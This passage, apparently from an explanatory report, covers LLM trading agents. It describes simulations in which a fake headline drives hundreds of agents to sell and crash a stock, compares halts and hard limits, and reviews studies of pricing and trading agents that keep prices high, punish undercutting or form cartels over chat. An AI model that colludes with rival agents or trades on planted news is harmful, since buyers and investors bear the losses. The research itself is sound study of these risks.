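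Selling on such a headline can be reasonable. If an investigation would cut the price by 30%, even a modest chance that the report is true could justify a sale. The models also couldn't search for confirmation before answering, though many real agents can, so the test shows how they act when they must decide from a single report. The harm comes mainly from many agents selling at once.

### Four hundred agents and one headline

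To measure that harm, Wang and Saxena fed these decisions into a simulated market for one stock, whose fundamental value stayed at $100. The price moved every second in proportion to net orders, and the price impact rose up to fivefold as volatility increased. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Each agent held 300 shares, decided once every 240 seconds and sold its whole position in a single order.

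The price stops falling when the value traders buy as many shares as everyone else sells, so under steady selling

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

For example, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. A larger program, meant to resemble the 2010 flash crash, sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%.

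Four hundred agents also hold a total of 120,000 shares. The fake headline reached about 93% of the agents, and they sold within one four-minute cycle, at an average of 467 shares a second. The formula predicts a fall of $5.83, but the deepest fall averaged about 9.6%. Order size presumably explains the difference. When several orders for 300 shares arrive within a few seconds, the value traders can't keep up, and price impact rises, so each order lowers the price more.

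Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. With 400 agents, the agents' owners lost about 5% of their holdings, while an attacker who had sold short before posting the headline would have profited without breaking into any agent's account.

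Even without an attacker, DeepSeek agents deepened the price falls in the other two tests. With 400 of these agents, the small sell program lowered the price by 6.7% instead of 2.6%, and the fall on the scale of 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. The first sales put the agents' positions at a loss, which made them more likely to sell and push the price down further. Gemini agents deepened the larger fall only to 10.8%, and Luna agents didn't affect it.

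These figures come from only nine answers per model in each market state, but DeepSeek's result stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases when the answers were resampled. In a separate check, Luna made each agent's decision live, at prices its own sales had already moved. The headline then caused a crash in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same rate as with the stored answers.

### Halts and limits outside the model

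Wang and Saxena ran the simulation because the published designs they had rated lacked basic safeguards. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for an LLM. No paper described a design that both recorded where its news came from and required a second source. Seven designs had released code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The paper on a system called QuantAgent described a risk agent and a stop-loss that were missing from its code.

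The ratings cover academic prototypes, and none of their released code could send an order to a broker. The ratings don't show that commercial products lack these controls, and the Vibe-Trading framework described earlier does enforce limits outside the model. But anyone who connected one of the prototypes to a brokerage account would have to add the controls.

The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, in the simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents. It covers three such safeguards and the pause that US exchanges use.

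| Safeguard | Fake headline | Small sell program | Fall like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Second source required | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic halt | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

Requiring a second source stopped agents from trading on the fake headline but had no effect when they reacted to prices. It would also fail if a second outlet copied the first, as happened with Emulex. The hard limits stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position and barred it from holding more than 300 shares. These limits did not prevent every headline crash, because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

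The automatic halt blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. In this market, a fall of only about 0.2% was enough to trigger it, which explains why it worked so well. It also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trades moved the price. Real prices jump more often than the simulation's random noise, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice.

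A loss limit that sells the position, like an ordinary stop-loss order, made matters far worse. With the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, as each round of sales triggered more agents' stop-losses. A sensible rule for one account can therefore be dangerous when hundreds of agents trading the same share follow it.

To test whether a halt traps investors when the bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the fundamental value by 8%. Without safeguards, agents pushed the price about 10% below the new fundamental value, and their owners did worse than if they had held. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

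### Why Limit Up-Limit Down did not start

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading or limits prices after a large move. After the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Even then, Berman expected a better rule to replace it. The replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, is still in use.

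Limit Up-Limit Down prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is normally 5% on either side. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A mistaken order can therefore push the price only to the edge of the band, and trading continues if the price moves back within 15 seconds.

In the simulation, the fake headline never triggered the pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the band moved down with the price. Suppose a share has stood at $100 and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is by then

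(60 × $100 + 240 × $96) / 300 = $96.80

where $96 is the average price during the fall. The lower edge of the band is 5% below $96.80, or $91.96, so a share that has lost 8% in four minutes is still just inside it. An instant fall of more than 5% would have hit the edge at once. The agents' slowness helped their sales to escape a rule designed for faster traders.

Smaller companies normally have a 10% band, so the pause is even harder to trigger in the thin markets where agents could do the most harm. A crash in one share would not trigger the market-wide halts either, because they depend on the S&P 500. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, and they close for the day at 20%.

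### Order size, timing and money

The simulated crash depends on agents selling everything at once. When 200 DeepSeek agents split each sale into two orders over a cycle, about 15% of runs crashed after the headline, down from around 90%. With four orders, none did. With 400 agents, every run crashed either way, so splitting orders only raises the number of agents needed for a crash. Professional firms routinely split orders, and a broker could do it automatically for agents.

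Timing matters at least as much. Wang and Saxena gave all agents a 240-second cycle in the main runs, although real agents differ in speed. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline caused a crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Robinhood's default of having customers approve each trade would spread sales over hours. Scheduled trading could concentrate them if thousands of agents start at the same time. When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the fall on the scale of 2010 deepened to 35.9%, because they sold again before the value traders could catch up.

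The risk of a crash also depends on how much money the agents hold, not only on how many there are. Wang and Saxena found that about 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep as their main one, and noted that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent held $30,000 of the same share, for a total of $45 million, which is up to 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. The average agentic account had only about $1,700, so it would take some 26,000 of them, all fully invested in one share, to hold as much. In the thinner main market, 300 agents held $9 million, equal to about 5,300 average accounts, so for now a small company's shares are more at risk.

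The recovery was also built into the simulation. Its value traders always knew that the share was worth $100 and never stopped buying below that price. In 2010, many potential buyers were unsure what anything was worth and left the market. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' demand, the simulated 2010-style fall reached 18.4% without any agents and 31.6% with 400 agents.

The safeguards may therefore work less well in a real market. In the simulation, halting the agents removed sellers and left the value traders in place. In a real market, some of the halted agents would be market makers or would buy after a fall, as Gemini sometimes did. If agents were halted at different times, buyers could disappear while other agents were still selling, as happened when market makers paused separately in 2010.

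## What pricing algorithms show about collusion without agreement

If market-making agents tacitly keep the spread on ROAR at ten cents, any one of them could quote a nine-cent spread and take most of the orders. Research on whether software can learn not to undercut rivals began with programs that set prices for ordinary products, where researchers can calculate the outcomes under competition and under a cartel.

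### Why a high price needs a threat

Many of these experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers pay $1 for each unit and set their prices at the same time each period. Their products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts many of the customers but not all. The share who buy from seller 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per period:

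| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 |
| Cartel benchmark | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.80 |
| Seller undercuts the cartel price | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.20 |

At the competitive benchmark, neither seller gains by changing its price alone. The two sellers earn the most combined at the cartel benchmark, but either could earn $7.40 more by undercutting the other.

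Suppose the rival responds to any undercutting by charging $1.47 forever, a strategy called grim trigger. The undercutter gains $7.40 once and then loses $11.50 in every later period. Let γ (gamma) be the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. Keeping the high price pays if

γ ≥ gain / (gain + loss) = 7.40 / (7.40 + 11.50) = 0.39

so even fairly impatient sellers could sustain the cartel price. With four sellers, the threshold rises to 0.56, because an undercutter can take customers from three rivals.

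The threat also depends on the rival noticing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a rival that detects undercutting with probability m:

γ ≥ gain / (gain + m × loss)

If m is 10%, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.39 to 0.87. Anything that helps rivals see each other's prices therefore makes collusion easier.

These conditions show only that a high price can last. Charging the competitive price forever is also stable, and the theory doesn't predict which of the two a given pair of programs will reach. Researchers therefore run the programs and place the outcome on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (cartel):

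profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The price index is the same formula with prices in place of profits.

### What Q-learning programs learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put Q-learning programs into this market. Such a program keeps a table with an estimated long-run payoff, Q, for each price it could charge in each situation. Here the situation, s, is the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the previous period. After charging price a and seeing the result, the program updates one entry:

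new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + γ × best Q in the new situation]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. For example, suppose α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95. Both sellers have been charging $1.92, and the program's estimate for cutting to $1.66 is 650. It makes the cut and earns 41.2. Its best estimate in the new situation is only 600, because the rival has usually responded to such cuts with cuts of its own. The new estimate is 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (41.2 + 0.95 × 600), or about 644. The rival's past responses have slightly lowered the value for undercutting in the program's table, even though the program has no concept of a threat.

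The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. They sometimes chose prices at random, but did so less often over time. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, each lasting until the programs' preferred prices stopped changing. In the baseline experiment, the profit index averaged about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Programs can end up charging too much because they fail to find the best price, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. Earlier work had found high prices even among programs that had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish a rival for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested for punishment directly. After learning had finished, they forced one program to undercut for a single period, then let both programs choose freely again. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices returned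 to their earlier levels over the next several periods. In most cases, the program lost more from undercutting than it gained.

Later work has narrowed the result. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, recounts that several researchers have argued that programs can settle on high prices because they explored too little. Lee also reports that others found programs can end up competing when they also learn what other prices would have earned. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven standard learning programs against one another in a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One of the seven often kept prices high, but 20 of the 21 pairings without it ended at competitive prices.

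Learning also took hundreds of thousands of periods. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 800 years to complete 300,000 periods. A program that trades every second would need three and a half days, but it would lose money on its experiments unless it trained in a simulation first.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), in which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. A station might adopt software because its margins are already changing. To reduce that problem, they predicted each station's adoption from decisions at its brand's headquarters.

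Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. In an earlier version of the study, from August 2020, they put that rise at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had adopted.

This contrast is the most informative result because software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped a station with no competitor, or one whose only competitor had not adopted it. The delay could mean that the programs needed time to learn. But the data show margins, not the programs' strategies, so simpler explanations remain possible. For example, two programs that match each other's price cuts within minutes make undercutting pointless, even if neither has learned anything.

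Both studies predate LLM agents, which need no long training because they have already read a great deal about pricing, including textbooks on collusion.

### LLM agents and the wording of their instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw its costs, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits. It then wrote down plans and insights for its next turn and set a price. It didn't know the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the two agents could communicate only through prices.

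Fish and colleagues told every agent to maximise long-run profit and tested two versions of the instructions in 21 markets each. The profit wording added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The sales wording encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Under the sales wording, prices over the last 50 periods averaged about $1.69, roughly halfway from the competitive to the cartel benchmark. Prices were much higher under the profit wording, sometimes above the cartel price, and total profits came close to a cartel's.

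When asked, agents with the profit wording also said that a lower price would sell more, so the sales wording added emphasis rather than new information. In theory, adding to the sales wording that earlier profit is better than later profit should have weakened collusion, but the average price barely changed.

In a 2026 update of the paper, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, giving a price index of 0.71 and a profit index of 0.43. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that wording had the same effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices were lower. With the profit wording, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the sales wording.

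### Do the agents punish undercutting?

Judging from their notes, the GPT-4 agents seem to have expected punishment. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then reset markets to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about a price war. Prices rose by an average of 4 cents, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore influenced the agents' decisions, though 4 cents is only about a tenth of the gap between the two benchmarks.

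Actual punishment was much weaker. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's price in the next was about 1 cent lower under the profit wording and 0.2 cents lower under the sales wording. An agent that undercuts the cartel price gains $7.40 and would lose less than $3 in total to a response as weak as the one under the profit wording. These averages mostly reflect small price changes, so they may understate the response to a large cut. Still, the GPT-4 agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that their rivals wouldn't have fought.

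How developers connect a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that set one price per period and read the full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high even in the winner-takes-all market. Agents that read only summaries of their own results, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

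### When the agents differ

Real competitors rarely use identical software. Keppo and colleagues tested one difference between agents at a time, using agents based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Patient agents had instructions to discount future profit by a factor of γ = 0.95 per period, and impatient agents to consider only the current period's profit. The table gives averages over ten runs. Each price index uses the competitive and cartel prices for that number of sellers.

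| Sellers | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 0.73 |
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 0.32 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 0.23 |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58* | 0.24 |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 0.67 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 1.00 |
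| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 0.42 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51* | 0.26 |

\* Prices had not settled after 1,000 periods, so this is the lowest seller's price at the end.

Differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the theory predicts, while a difference in model size had little effect. Five sellers priced at least 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, which is about $1.31. Keppo and colleagues put the gap at only 3% because they compare every price with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47. Three agents reached exactly the price a cartel would choose.

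The results with GPT-5-mini are less reassuring. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the cartel price. The price fell to $2.00 when the agents differed in patience and $2.09 when they differed in information, still more than a cartel would charge. At $2.31, so many customers stop buying that the profit index is only about 0.14, so the market would look almost competitive if judged by profit alone.

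Lee compared developers by running markets of four agents on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. There were 11 combinations, with 20 runs of each. When all four agents used the same model, the profit index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its prices drifted far above the cartel level, not because its agents competed.

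Mixing models had no consistent effect. Two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, higher than either model alone, while a market with one agent of each kind reached 0.02. The opening prices help explain this. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped adjusting, so a market with two Gemini agents tended to settle at a higher price. With only 20 runs per combination, the effects of most mixtures are uncertain.

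The agents that kept prices up earned less than the agents that undercut them. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, DeepSeek charged about six cents less and had a profit index of 0.87, compared with Gemini's 0.59. After period 30, a Gemini agent responded to new undercutting with a price cut only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent 18%. When Fish and colleagues paired their two wordings, the agent with the sales wording also charged less and earned more.

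So some of these high prices probably persist because of inertia rather than a threat of retaliation. Buyers pay too much either way, but prices held up by inertia may not last as long. If a threat sustains the price, undercutting fails and the price recovers. If inertia does, a rival that experiments with lower prices can take customers without retaliation, and competition may return once other sellers copy it. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, can distinguish the two cases, and an audit of trading agents could use the same idea.

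### How US airlines signalled through published fares

In most of these experiments, sellers could send a message only by changing the price customers paid. In the early 1990s, US airlines had a cheaper way to send messages. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) collected airlines' fares and distributed them electronically to reservation systems and other airlines. Each fare could carry a first ticket date, the day it would go on sale.

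Suppose an airline files a $50 increase on one route with a first ticket date two weeks away. No customer can buy at the new fare yet, so the airline loses no sales. Its rivals see the filing and can file the same increase. If they don't, the airline can withdraw or postpone its own before the date arrives. Airlines could also attach codes to fares to link one route to another. When an airline discounted a rival's main route as a threat, it could use the codes to show that it was responding to the rival's discount elsewhere.

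In December 1992, the US government accused eight airlines and ATP of using the system to raise fares and eliminate discounts. The defendants settled without a trial or an admission, United and USAir first and the others in 1994. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) gives the terms for the second group. For ten years, those airlines could not publish first ticket dates, share the tags that identified groups of fares, or file fares "intended solely to communicate" their plans to other airlines.

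The settlement still let airlines discuss possible fare changes in public if they gave no dates, amounts or particular routes. They could advertise when a sale would end, as long as the advertisement was likely to reach a meaningful number of potential customers, and they could consider rivals' published fares when setting their own. The restrictions thus fell mainly on precise messages that were more useful to competitors than to customers.

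### Agents that post their intentions

An agent on a platform such as AI-Trader can publish its strategy before it trades. Suppose a market-making agent posts, "I will quote a ten-cent spread on ROAR tomorrow and match anyone who goes lower." As with a fare that has a first ticket date, the agent loses no money by posting, and rivals can respond before any customer trades. Rivals also learn from the post how the agent will punish undercutting, which the pricing agents had to infer from past prices.

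Posts could also make undercutting easier to detect. Public order books usually don't show who placed an order, so a market maker may not know which rival narrowed its quote. If agents publish their trades with prices and times, the probability of detection, m, rises, and less patient agents can sustain a wide spread.

Some evidence suggests that LLM agents would use such a channel. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which agents were told to maximise profit and could chat if they wished, but were not told to collude. Models from every major developer used the chat to form cartels and set minimum prices. In one message, a seller proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting". However, these sellers were messaging each other, and a public post is a less direct way to reach an understanding.

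The airline comparison fits a few market makers that compete every day much better than thousands of small retail accounts, where no single agent's response would deter the others. An agent could also easily promise a ten-cent spread in a post and then quote nine cents, so rivals would have reason to believe the post only if the agent's past posts had matched its trades.

The settlement's distinction between messages for customers and messages for competitors would be harder to apply to agents, because the same agent might be both. A rating of ROAR is useful to anyone who might buy the share, while tomorrow's planned spread is useful mostly to other market makers. But an agent might use a rival's planned spread both to decide when to trade and to set its own quote.

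## Collusion between trading agents

Market-making agents that collude behave much like the sellers in the pricing experiments, except that they keep spreads wide instead of prices high. Agents that trade on information collude by trading less. Suppose two agents have read a filing closely and know that ROAR is worth $51, while everyone else expects $50. Each profits by buying below $51, but every purchase raises the price and leaves less profit for both. If both buy fewer shares, they pay less for each share and earn more in total. The price also stays further from $51, so people who use it to judge the company's value are worse informed.

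Buying more is the equivalent of undercutting, because an agent that buys more while its rival holds back takes a larger share of the profit.

### Two informed agents in the Kyle market

Economists usually analyse this kind of trading with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, informed traders privately learn what a share is worth, and noise traders place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, so it can't tell who is informed. It sets the price by the rule

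price = expected value + λ × total orders

where λ (lambda) is the price impact, in dollars, of each thousand shares. The share then pays out its value, and the next period starts with a new one.

An agent's trading intensity, β (beta), is the number of shares, in thousands, that it buys for each dollar by which the value exceeds the expected value. Suppose the value has a standard deviation of $1 and noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. When ROAR is worth $1 more than expected, two agents raise the price by an average of λ(β₁ + β₂), so agent 1's average profit, in thousands of dollars, is

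β₁ × [1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)]

Agent 1 maximises its profit by choosing β₁ = (1 − λβ₂)/(2λ). In the competitive benchmark both agents follow this rule, so each has an intensity of 1/(3λ). The market maker sets λ = B/(B² + 1), where B is the agents' combined intensity, so that the price is the best estimate of the value given total orders. Solving the two equations gives λ = 0.471 and an intensity of 0.71 for each agent. A cartel facing the same λ would maximise the joint profit, B × (1 − λB), by choosing B = 1/(2λ), which is an intensity of 0.53 for each agent.

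| Situation | Agent's order | Rival's order | Average price rise | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 707 shares | 707 shares | 66.7 cents | $236 |
| Cartel benchmark | 530 shares | 530 shares | 50.0 cents | $265 |
| Agent cheats on the cartel | 795 shares | 530 shares | 62.5 cents | $298 |

The cartel earns 12.5% more than the competitive profit. The two sellers in the pricing market could gain 52%, so informed traders have less reason to collude than the sellers do.

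The traders also have to be more patient than the two sellers. If the rival responds to cheating by trading at the competitive intensity forever, the cheater gains $33 once and loses $29 in every later period. The cartel can then last only if γ, the value today of a dollar earned next period, is at least 33/(33 + 29) = 0.53, compared with 0.39 for the two sellers. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put the threshold for three traders at 0.57, and the same formula gives 0.75 for ten.

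Cheating is also harder to detect. A seller can see its rival's price, but an informed trader may see only the market price or the total of all orders. The cheating trader in the table buys 265 extra shares, while noise orders routinely swing by 1,000, so a rival that punished every suspicious total would mostly be responding to noise.

Because the table holds λ fixed, the cartel's entire gain is the market maker's loss. A market maker that adapted to the cartel would raise λ to 0.5, and noise traders would lose 6% more than under competition. Total orders would then remove half of the market's uncertainty about the value, measured as variance, instead of two-thirds.

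### Price triggers and bad luck

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used Q-learning programs as the informed traders. Programs of this kind had learned to punish undercutting in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market. Each program knew the share's current value, remembered only the previous period's value and price, and could not communicate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also added investors who ignored news and bought more when the price was below the share's long-run average value. The market maker tried to limit both its pricing errors and the number of shares it had to hold.

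Goldstein reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs reached collusive profits when noise trading was low and, for a different reason, when it was high, but not in between.

When there is little noise, the price mostly reflects the programs' own orders, so an unexpectedly large move suggests that one of them has cheated. The programs learned to respond to such moves by trading aggressively for a while, which lowered everyone's profit. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues proved that fully rational traders could sustain it only if noise is low and the investors who ignore news are not very sensitive to price. Otherwise, either the price doesn't reveal cheating clearly enough, or it responds too strongly to informed orders for the cartel to be worthwhile.

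With a lot of noise, the programs learned no such strategy. They traded cautiously because of how Q-learning handles luck. Suppose an aggressive order earns either 30 or −10, depending on the noise orders, and averages 10. A cautious order always earns 9. A program starts with the correct averages, gives each new result a weight of 0.15 and, for simplicity, ignores later periods. One unlucky result lowers its estimate for the aggressive order to

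0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−10) = 7

The cautious order now looks better, so the program switches to it. It then gets no new results to correct its estimate of the aggressive order unless it tries that order again at random. A lucky result would have raised the estimate to 13, but the program would then have kept placing aggressive orders, and two bad results in a row would have brought the estimate below 9. The program therefore corrects overestimates of the aggressive order more readily than underestimates, which makes it too cautious. When every program learns this excess caution, they all earn more than they would in competition. Dou and colleagues call the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the biased learning "artificial stupidity".

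Changing the market can reveal whether price triggers or biased learning sustains the trading programs' collusive profits. Greater patience raised profits when price triggers sustained them, but made little difference when biased learning did. Less noise strengthened the price triggers and weakened the bias. The programs profited mainly from investors who ignore news under price triggers, and from noise traders under biased learning.

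In both cases, markets became less liquid and prices less informative, so Goldstein argues that regulators should care about both. A worse price harms investors just as much when nobody planned it.

All the programs in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues think this helps collusion but is not essential to it, and they compare a shared AI supplier to the hub of a cartel whose members never talk to each other. In a further experiment, the programs could choose how quickly to forget old results, which determines how biased their learning is. Sometimes they all settled on a crude version of the algorithm, even though any one of them could have gained by switching to a better one. This seems unlikely to last among trading firms, whose engineers look for such improvements.

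These results may not carry over to real markets, because a program's behaviour depends on the market in which it learned, and the market in this experiment has no order book and a new asset every period. Goldstein also suggests that the results should carry over, because programs can't detect whether they are in an experiment. That is true of a program that is only a table of numbers, but LLM agents may recognise a test, as Gemini did with the 2013 White House hoax.

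### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu count an outcome as collusion only if rivals would punish an agent that cheated, so, like Calvano and colleagues, they tested for punishment. They saved a running market, copied it, and forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one period. The original and the copy used the same random draws, so differences in the rival's later behaviour came from the cheating, apart from some randomness in how the models run.

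Suppose two sellers both charge $1.81, and experimenters copy the market and cut one seller's price to $1.63 in the copy. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but $1.81 in the original, its response is 1 because it matched the full cut. Sellers that care only about current profit also follow a cut partway, typically with a response of about 0.4, so only a larger response can indicate punishment. In financial markets, the response is the change in the rival's trading intensity, and a rival that doesn't punish has a response of zero.

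| Agents | Market | Rival's response | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | Pricing | 1.30 | No |
| Q-learning programs | Trading, standard noise | 0.00 | Yes |
| Q-learning programs | Trading, low noise | 0.41 | Yes, slightly |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | Trading | 0.34 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | Trading | 0.00 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Trading | 0.02 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | Pricing | 0.09 | Yes |
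| GPT-5.2 | Pricing | 1.01 | Unclear |

In the standard trading market, the Q-learning programs' trading intensity was 86% of the way from the competitive benchmark to the cartel benchmark. That outcome alone would suggest a cartel, but when one program cheated, its rival never reacted, and the cheat gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs designed to consider only the current period, which future punishment could not deter, traded even less.

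A program trading alone, with nobody to collude with, was also too cautious. The best intensity for a lone trader is 1. When the program ignored future profit, it fell short of that by about 0.91 × √α, where α is the weight on each new result, so the shortfall is 0.35 when α = 0.15. When Tran and Yu changed the learning rule so that programs also learned what their other possible orders would have earned, two rivals traded at roughly the competitive level.

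These results fit Dou and colleagues' theory, because their proof rules out price triggers in a market priced as efficiently as Kyle's. The two teams largely agree about what the programs do at high noise but disagree about whether to call it collusion. At low noise, Tran and Yu found some support for price triggers. The rival's response was positive in all five sets of runs and statistically significant in three, while programs that ignored the future showed no response. The response was too weak to make cheating unprofitable, although the cheat gained only about 1% of a period's competitive profit.

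### Language models that look like a cartel

Tran and Yu ran 140 of these tests on LLM traders that had no instruction to punish. The rival's response was significantly above zero in two tests, about as many as chance would produce. This is weaker evidence than 140 tests would usually provide, because in 116 of them agents saw only the total of all orders, and under those conditions even an agent told to punish barely reacted to cheating. The other 24, in which agents could see each other's orders, are more informative, and none showed significant punishment. The untrained models also earned no more than the competitive profit, so there was no collusion for punishment to sustain.

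Some agents still looked like a cartel, because models without reasoning hardly adjusted their orders to the amount of noise trading. The best intensity is proportional to noise, because a trader can hide a larger order among more random ones. Suppose two agents always use an intensity of 0.9. If noise orders have a standard deviation of 500 shares, the competitive intensity is 0.35, so the agents are trading far too aggressively. If the standard deviation is 2,000, the competitive intensity is 1.41 and the cartel's is 1.06, so the same agents trade even less aggressively than a cartel would and appear to be colluding. Qwen3-8B behaved almost exactly like this. GPT-5.5, which reasoned before each order, traded at the competitive intensity in both kinds of market.

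In pricing, only one of nine prompted models, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It fully matched a 10% cut, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched 0.37 of it. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of its high-price sessions and changed the objective to current profit alone. The model then matched 0.40 of the cut, even though it could still read its earlier plan to match cuts, so its punishment was strategic. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

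These tests also weaken some earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment from the way GPT-4 agents' prices followed their rivals' previous prices. Tran and Yu found the same pattern, twice as strong, in gpt-oss-20b agents told to ignore future profit. Written plans were no more reliable as evidence, since several models wrote about price wars but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small models to set prices. One learned against a seller that copied its last price, and another against a seller that kept undercutting it. Each then faced a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one model in the first pair cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, so undercutting was profitable. In the second pair, the other model matched the cut, and the cut lost money in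 four of nine training runs. Even then, cuts of up to 5% were profitable in the pairs tested with several sizes of cut, so the collusion was fragile.

These results cover only one-period cheating in two simple markets. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 only in the pricing market, so nobody knows whether a model that punishes sellers for cheating would also punish traders. They tested no GPT model above GPT-5.5, and the agents Robinhood now offers its customers run on newer models.

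### Why the cause determines the remedy

If a cartel depends on punishing cheaters, making cheating harder to see should weaken it. A market could do this by publishing less about who traded, or by publishing it later. The same measure could backfire with programs that are cautious because of biased learning, since they will abandon even more of their aggressive orders if it makes their results noisier. Those programs need a better learning rule or a lower weight on each new result.

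The objective in the prompt may affect LLM agents' behavior more than the market's rules do. A single sentence about future profit determined whether GPT-5.2 used punishment. Telling non-reasoning traders exactly how the market maker set prices barely improved their orders.

Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent, because programs can reach collusive outcomes without either. Tran and Yu's results suggest that profits alone would be a poor replacement. A standard based on profits would catch programs that had only learned badly and miss agents that punish but have not yet reached high prices.

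### When sellers can talk

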